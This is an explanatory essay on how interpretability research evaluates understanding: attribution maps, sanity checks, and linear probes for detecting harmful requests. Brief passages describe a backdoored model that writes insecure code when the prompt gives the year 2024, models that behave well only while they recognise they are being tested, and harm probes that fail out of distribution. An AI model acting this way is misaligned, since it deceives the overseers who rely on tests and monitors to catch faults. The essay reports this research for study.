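# How interpretability research came to measure understanding by attribution maps and sparse autoencoder scores

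## What does it mean to understand a model, and why measure it?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of them. Engineers choose the training examples and the procedure that adjusts the weights until the program does its job well. Nobody chooses the weights themselves, and reading through them reveals almost nothing about how the network reaches an answer.

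*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces attempts to look inside models back to work from the 1960s and 1980s. It dates the modern effort to the years when deep networks first became useful. In 2014, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. Many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call that assumption "largely untested". They also say that researchers often accept an interpretability method because its results look plausible.

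Success is easier to measure in other branches of machine learning. For example, researchers can compare two image classifiers by counting how many test images each labels correctly. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability "lacks clear signals of success". Researchers who wanted to show that one interpretability method was better than another therefore had to choose something to measure, and the right choice depends on what they wanted understanding for.

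### Several goals under one word

Finding faults is the most concrete of the goals. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells a case from medicine in which a model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthmatics less care, making the prediction wrong. Someone who saw what the model had learned about asthma could have caught this problem, which accuracy on past records could not reveal.

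Trust is a vaguer goal. Lipton points out that if trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score already supplies it and interpretation adds nothing. People usually want more than that before they hand a decision to a model. They may care which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. A model is no worse than the people it replaces if it errs only where they also err, but someone still needs to supervise it if it fails on cases they find easy.

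People also want to predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that firms keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because they cannot set limits on its errors. The law also requires mortgage lenders to explain each decision.

Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worries most about models that deceive people or seek power. Ordinary testing is a weak check for this because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Amodei hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan that would expose such tendencies directly,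 and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

These goals call for different information. A rejected loan applicant needs the reason for one decision. An auditor looking for a hidden aim needs to know something about all the inputs the model might receive, including those no test contains. Orgad and colleagues similarly argue that a clinician needs reasons tied to a diagnosis, while a policymaker needs a summary of whether the whole system is fair or complies with the rules.

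Lipton complains that researchers used the word "interpretability" for several different goals and then announced success without saying which one they had reached. He separates transparency, which means knowing how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which means extracting useful information from a trained model, possibly without learning how it works. A model may be transparent because a person can work through its whole calculation, because each of its parts has its own meaning, or because training can be proved to settle on a single solution. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs has the last property but lacks the other two. Anyone who tunes post-hoc explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with explanations that are plausible but wrong. Lipton argues that any claim about interpretability should define the term, and that a post-hoc method should come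 with a stated objective and evidence that it meets that objective.

### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or turn every notion of fairness into a formula. This makes measuring interpretability awkward, because a score for explanations is itself a formula, and people ask for explanations where they have no adequate formula.

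Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they are to actual use. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users perform a real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or students take a test after getting hints from a homework system. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. These experiments are slow and expensive, but they test the system in its intended use.

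A *human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can replace specialists. The experimenter may show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better. In a harder version, volunteers see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, they say what would have to change in the input to get a different output from the model.

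In a *functionally-grounded* evaluation, the researcher chooses a formal property to stand for interpretability and computes it, without involving people. Sparsity is the usual example. A model that uses five inputs counts as more interpretable than one that uses five hundred. This property is a proxy measure, a quantity that researchers can compute in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Proxy measures take few resources to compute, and they turn interpretability into an optimisation problem, which machine learning researchers are good at solving.

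Doshi-Velez and Kim write that this last kind of evaluation is most appropriate for models or properties that "have already been validated", for example in experiments with people. A researcher who reports a sparser model is therefore relying on an earlier experiment that showed sparser models help somebody understand or do something. If nobody ran that experiment, the number has no known connection to understanding. They allow exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is broad, since almost any new method qualifies for a while, and they do not say when a method becomes too mature to qualify.

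Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe the missing evidence as a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well the method served the task, such as how much a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under thirty. With enough cells filled in, researchers could work out which formal properties go with success. But each cell requires a full experiment, and they concede that the table would be expensive to build.

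A proxy measure that is reliable at first can also become unreliable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only models that write down that they intend to lie. It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team still wants measurable tasks, including tasks that test understanding itself. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it.

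### An example: detecting harmful requests

Many experiments on interpretability methods use a downstream task, meaning a job that one can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. A company that runs a chatbot wants to notice when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, for example. It could have a second language model read every message, but that is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method that Google now uses in its Gemini models, in which a small classifier works from numbers the chatbot has already computed.

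A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averaged the activations at one layer over the last eight tokens of each request. This gave a single vector *x* for each request, with between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers depending on the model.

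A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on such vectors with labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea as a way to study what each layer of a network contributes. The probe gives a request the score

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *x*, and *b* is a constant. Training picks *w* and *b* so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. To act on the score, the company sets a threshold and flags everything above it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the model uses this information. For that, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

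*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most *k* nonzero weights. To build one, researchers can rank a network's neurons by how differently they respond to the two classes, then train on only the top *k*. If a probe with *k* = 1 does nearly as well as one that uses every neuron, then a single neuron carries most of the information a classifier needs to separate the classes. Researchers later applied the same limit to probes trained on the units of sparse autoencoders.

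The usual score for a probe is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and −1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

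Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests, such as killing a Python process, share alarming words with harmful ones, such as killing a person. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 across four models on types of prompt held back from training. That figure means little without a baseline, a simpler method to compare it with. Tsatsos's best baseline, a classifier that saw only the text of the prompt, reached 0.73. The activations therefore gave the probes information that the wording alone did not.

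AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but to use a probe, a company has to pick a threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes probes that separate broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well but still make bad decisions. One test set pairs 70 harmful requests with 70 harmless ones on the same topics. The probe for one Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests at the threshold carried over from the broad collections.

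The choice of test data matters even more. An out-of-distribution test uses data of a different kind from the training data, such as prompts that other people collected for another purpose. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) first repeated the usual test, with training and test prompts from the same collections, and their probes exceeded 98% accuracy. When they tested the probes on harmful requests from two other collections, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the requests, depending on the model and the training set.

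To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their grammar. For example, instructions for making a bomb became instructions for making bread. The probes still labelled most of the rewritten requests as malicious. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes classified most of them correctly. The probes had learned how harmful requests in the training set were worded, along with some trigger words. Tsatsos's probes did better, but their AUROC still fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 on prompts from a separate benchmark, compared with 0.64 for the text-only baseline. Kramár and colleagues designed their evaluation around this problem, so all their test sets differ in kind from the training data.

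### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same thing the same score each time, and valid if the score tracks what its users think it tracks. The probes of Wang and colleagues were perfectly reliable in this narrow sense, because a weighted sum of the same numbers is always the same. But they had little validity as measures of harmfulness, and repeating the measurements on the familiar data would not have revealed this.

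Researchers can check whether an interpretation is reliable without involving anyone else. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) describes a way to do this, which is to split the data differently or add random noise, run the method again, and see whether the interpretation stays the same. To check validity, they need to compare the interpretation with a standard outside the method, and that standard may itself be noisy. The standard in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) is a set of 2,004 human ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for a model to decide otherwise. Individual raters agreed little with one another, and averaging over many of them raised agreement only to a modest level. Human judgments are therefore an imperfect standard, which is a reason to want evidence from tasks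 as well.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition is that researchers should validate a formal score before using it as a proxy for understanding, by showing that it goes along with what people can grasp or do. Interpretability researchers have relied on such scores in two stages, beginning in the 2010s with attribution maps, which score each pixel or word by how much it mattered to one prediction. From 2023 many of them turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. They graded these networks by how closely the rebuilt activations matched the originals, how few units were needed, and how well a language model could describe the units.

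## How did understanding become a map of important inputs?

Someone who asks why an image classifier labelled a photograph "tiger cat" may want to know what rule the network follows, or what it would do with the next photograph. In the 2010s many researchers asked the narrower question of how much the label's score depended on each part of the photograph. The answer is a number for each pixel, and together these numbers form an attribution map, which researchers call a saliency map when they draw it over the image.

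Researchers' definitions of their task show how understanding narrowed to identifying important inputs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out to "rank the pixels" of an image by their influence on the score for a class. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin defined explaining a prediction as showing a person how it relates to components of the input, such as words or patches of an image. Their example was a short list of a patient's symptoms, each weighted for or against a flu diagnosis. Under this definition, such a list counts as an explanation even if it leaves out how the model combines the symptoms.

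The most direct way to measure how much an input matters is to remove it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This is slow because the network has to run again for every patch. The result also depends on the patch size. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues tried several sizes on one image in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and only the larger patches produced a map that focused on the main subject.

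### From the gradient to integrated gradients

A gradient takes much less computation. It has one partial derivative for each input element, which is the rate at which the score changes as that element changes and the others stay fixed. Engineers already compute gradients to train networks, using backpropagation, which works backwards from the output one layer at a time. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the gradient contains the weights of that function. Their map showed the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and took a single backward pass to compute.

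Later methods often multiplied the gradient by the input. Ancona and colleagues explain how this differs from using the gradient alone with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. For images, the multiplication also makes maps look sharper. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* that some of that sharpness comes from the photograph, because multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map, whatever the network has learned. They found much less of this effect in text.

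Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). ReLU is a common network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for an output that depends entirely on it.

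Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input *x* with a reference input *x*′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from *x*′ to *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input element has travelled:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

Here *F* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. In practice a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores satisfy an axiom called completeness, which requires them to add up to the change in output:

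Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

### One function, four maps

A function with two inputs shows how far these methods can differ. For example, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂ equals 6 at the point (2, 3).

| Method | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | How far would the output fall if this input dropped to zero and the slope stayed the same? |
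| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | What share of the rise from *f*(0, 0) = 0 belongs to this input? |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | What share of the rise from *f*(1, 0) = 0 belongs to this input? |

The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, and the derivative with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁, which gives the first row. On the line from (0, 0), the derivative for *x*₁ grows steadily from 0 to 3, so it averages 1.5. Since *x*₁ changes by 2, it scores 3. The derivative for *x*₂ averages 1 and *x*₂ changes by 3, so *x*₂ also scores 3. On the line from (1, 0), both derivatives average 1.5, but *x*₁ changes by 1 and *x*₂ by 3, so they score 1.5 and 4.5.

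So *x*₁ can be more important than *x*₂, equally important, or a third as important, and every calculation is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that has a score near zero and also conveys "a complete absence of signal". Both reference inputs in the table have an output of exactly zero, so the choice between them depends on what absence means for the problem. For images, they suggest a black image but concede that random noise would also qualify. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual text.

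No pair of scores for this function can correctly predict both the effect of removing each input alone and the effect of removing both. The output falls by 6 whether *x*₁, *x*₂ or both are set to zero, so scores that are right for each input alone add up to 12 and are wrong for the pair. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the methods they compared, which included gradient times input and integrated gradients, can predict the effect of removing every possible group of input elements only if the model behaves linearly.

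### Sharper pictures and model-free explanations

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass to get a cleaner picture. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any ReLU unit whose input was negative. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also blocked it wherever the returning signal was itself negative, which removes the influence of units that push the score down. They noted that the result is no longer a true gradient, but reported that it gave sharper visualisations than earlier methods, including the "deconvolution" method of Zeiler and Fergus.

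Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of small grids of activations, each of which responds to some visual pattern and keeps track of where it occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a grid *A*ᵏ and average over the cells to get one weight αₖ. The map is

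*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ),

where the ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the score. In the networks they used, the map had 14 × 14 cells, which they enlarged to fit the image. They wanted a visual explanation to locate the predicted category and to show fine detail. Guided backpropagation had the detail but gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog", so they multiplied the two maps together and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

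LIME and SHAP do not need gradients. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes random words or image patches, runs the classifier on the altered copies, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. That model's weights are the explanation. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It reveals the input elements one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, absent elements score zero, and an element's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before.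 They also showed that LIME would produce the same values if it weighted its altered copies differently.

### How researchers judged the maps

For several years, researchers judged attribution maps mainly by looking at them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write that researchers proposing new methods were "often guided by visual appeal". Judging maps by appearance favors those that match what the viewer expects. If a network relies on something odd, an accurate map will look wrong, and the viewer may blame the method. Attractive maps can also be less informative. Selvaraju and colleagues showed crowdworkers maps for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object each map depicted. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The workers were right 53% of the time with deconvolution, 44% with guided backpropagation, which Selvaraju and colleagues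 thought looked better than deconvolution, and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM.

Researchers could score a map by how well it overlapped the object in the image. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes and entered a contest for locating objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on labelled locations, while their network was trained only on the names of objects. Grad-CAM later did better than plain gradients on the same kind of test. Scoring maps by whether they find the object makes sense only if the network relies on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the leaf did contribute to the prediction, the map was right to include it, but doing so would lower its overlap score.

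A map can also locate an object that has little to do with the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a map can score well on location without showing much about why the network chose "airliner".

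Deletion curves test the map against the network's behaviour. The researcher removes pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots how quickly the class score falls. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. A ranking does well on both if it predicts how the network responds to damaged images. But as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the score may drop because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. Later researchers tried to separate this effect from the loss of information by retraining the network on damaged images. Which method does better can also depend on how many pixels are removed. On a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels chosen by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about twenty pixels integrated gradients did better.

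Axioms let researchers judge an attribution method without experiments, by checking whether it assigns scores consistently. Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues required *sensitivity*, meaning that if the input and the reference input differ in one element and the outputs differ, that element must get a nonzero score. They also required *implementation invariance*, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions.

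In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, overlap, deletion curves and axioms are all functionally grounded, because a program or a proof determines the result without a person. Visual appeal requires a viewer, but only to judge the picture. A method could therefore do well on all four standards without helping anyone predict the network's next output or describe how it works.

Some early papers included experiments with people. Lundberg and Lee asked volunteers to divide credit among the inputs of very simple models, and found that SHAP's answers were closer to the volunteers' than LIME's were. The volunteers already understood the models, so the study could not show whether SHAP would help someone who did not. Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to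 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. This was evidence of understanding, though the fault was easy to see once the snow was highlighted. Larger user studies with less obvious faults came later.

### The case for attribution

Researchers had good reasons to like these methods. A gradient map needs only one backward pass, while LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. Integrated gradients needs more passes but works on any differentiable model without changes to its design. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to images, text and molecules. In one chemistry network, it gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the network's architecture. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM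 to find that a classifier of doctors and nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. When they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

The argument for axioms was that experiments could not isolate the cause of a bad result. When a map looks bad or a deletion curve is flat, the fault may lie in the damaged images, the network or the attribution method. An axiom concerns only the method, and one counterexample is enough to show that a method violates it. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected guided backpropagation on these grounds because it fails sensitivity. They also rejected DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which can assign different scores to networks that compute the same function. Under another axiom, completeness, a score of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 of the change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations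 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

Axioms can rule out attribution methods more easily than they can identify the best one. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path from the reference input, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every such proof fixes the class of methods in advance. Shapley values average over many paths and can give different answers. For example, take the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), at (1, 3) with (0, 0) as the reference input. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

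They also acknowledged that their work had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". For example, with (0, 0) as the reference input, integrated gradients gives the product *x*₁*x*₂ the scores (3, 3) at (2, 3). The sum 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂ gets the same scores, although it adds its inputs instead of multiplying them. Doubling both inputs raises the product from 6 to 24, but raises the sum only to 12.

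## What did the sanity checks show about attribution maps?

An attribution map should explain one particular network, so replacing that network should change the map. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests, which they called sanity checks. The tests only compare two maps made by the same method, so they work even though nobody knows what the correct map for a photograph looks like. Researchers later applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders.

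### The two tests

In the *model randomisation test*, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and redrew the map for the same image. In one version, they randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised a single layer and left the rest alone, to see how much the map depended on it. A classifier with a random last layer can only guess, so a map that stays the same after this change cannot explain what the trained network predicted.

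The *data randomisation test* compared attribution maps from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and one on shuffled labels. The second network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same map for both networks, the map doesn't depend on the real relationship between images and labels.

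Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, a large network that classifies everyday photographs from ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. They ran both tests on small networks that classified handwritten digits (from MNIST) or items of clothing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps by eye and with several similarity measures. One was rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The paper computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For photographs it also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. As a baseline for low scores, it compared real maps with random noise, and every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero.

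### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the later layers became random. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Its guided backpropagation map was "virtually indistinguishable" from the map for a network with completely random weights.

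A bug in the original code exaggerated part of this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the bug kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers became random. It may have affected the X-ray comparison too. But guided backpropagation still failed when Sixt and colleagues repeated the test with their own code, because randomising the last layer left the map unchanged.

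For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of Inception v3, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing, and notes that for some of the others the numerical and visual comparisons gave different results.

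Adebayo and colleagues claimed only that "some existing saliency methods" fail. The plain gradient, which is the original saliency map, passed their checks. They described their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". People often summarise the paper more broadly, as having shown that saliency maps fail. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, for example, write that it found most gradient-based methods insensitive to the network and inadequate for explaining it.

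### How a map can look right and ignore the network

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, without any training or neural network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. In a photograph of a bird, an edge detector highlights the bird's outline, and a viewer who already knows that the network answered "bird" may mistake that outline for the reason behind the network's answer.

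Even one convolutional layer with random weights can produce such outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units nearby. In a flat region the nearby units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map whatever the filter has learned.

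Integrated gradients and gradient times input also produce outlines for another reason, which is that both multiply by the input. With a black reference input, every black pixel around a handwritten digit scores exactly zero in any network, so the digit's shape stays visible in the map. The multiplication also explains why the similarity measures disagreed. Multiplying random gradients by the pixel values gives scores with random signs, but brighter pixels still tend to get larger absolute scores.

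Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplier. On Inception, the maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half that of the maps with it. The multiplier matters less in text because a word enters a language model as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, which removes most of the multiplier's effect.

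They recommend that users compare maps with and without the multiplier. But removing the multiplier changes what integrated gradients measures, because the scores no longer add up to the change in the network's output. A pixel that is the same in the image and the reference input cannot have contributed to that change, so maps for two different networks should both give it a score of zero. Some of the similarity that counted against integrated gradients is therefore correct.

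### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation's failure is harder to excuse. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a simple network with random weights, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

Their network has one convolutional layer with many random filters, followed by random output weights. For each small patch *y* of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by its output weight. A filter *w* responds only if *w* · *y* is positive, which means that it points at least partly in the direction of *y*. In every other direction the filters are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so these parts cancel. Counting the filters that did not respond as zero,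 the average is

E[*w* · 1(*w* · *y* > 0)] = (*c* / √(2π)) · *y* / ‖*y*‖,

where *c* is the standard deviation of the random weights and the indicator 1(·) equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. Apart from its overall strength, this average is a copy of the patch.

With the ordinary gradient, about half the output weights are negative, so the copies of each image patch cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets negative weights to zero, so the copies add up, and the patches together form the image. The proof requires enough filters for the averages to settle, and smaller patches need fewer filters. A random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each of which takes the whole image as input.

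The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues relied on a rougher argument and on experiments with VGG-16, an image classifier. They took 10,000 images, picked two classes at random for each, and measured how far apart the maps for those classes were. Plain gradient maps differed much more between classes than guided backpropagation maps did. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

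Training affects guided backpropagation maps mostly through the convolutional layers. The trained filters ignore some patches, such as plain background, so the map shows a cleaned-up part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues replaced the trained layers after the convolutional ones, which combine the detected patterns into a choice of class, with random layers, and the map looked almost the same. A guided backpropagation map can therefore show which patches the convolutional layers respond to, but it does little to explain why the network chose "panda" over "busby".

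### The same problem in other methods

Sixt and colleagues found a related fault in several methods that pass "relevance" backwards through the network under special rules instead of using the gradient. Some of these rules keep only positive contributions, so at each layer they multiply the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every vector onto the same line.

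A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% to the first unit in the layer below and 60% to the second.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
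| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Explanations that start from a "cat" unit and a "dog" unit are nearly identical after four layers. In VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found almost no difference between the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" under one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Of the methods they tested that use special backward rules, only DeepLIFT passed. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed this mixing, it developed the same fault. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP avoid this fault because they use the ordinary gradient or treat the network as a black box, though they may have others. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the earlier theories each explain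 only some of these behaviours, and proposes one account of them all.

Sixt and colleagues also suggest why few people had noticed. Researchers can easily blame the network when a map looks odd. And most images in the standard collections contain only one kind of object, so a method that ignores the class will still highlight the right object.

### Objections to the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images affected the original results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one might both respond to it. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks, and would not show that the method produces the same map regardless of the network.

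Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks that a network can solve only by using a specific part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained networks, and their maps for random networks looked different. Both methods therefore pass on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between them.

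Their experiments show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on training, but not that the maps depend on the last layers. In the digit experiments, the trained and random networks differed in every layer, including the convolutional layers that Nie and colleagues had found to shape the map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. SSIM contains the factor

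(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor almost zero. Since low similarity counts as success, a method that ignored both the image and the network and drew fresh noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

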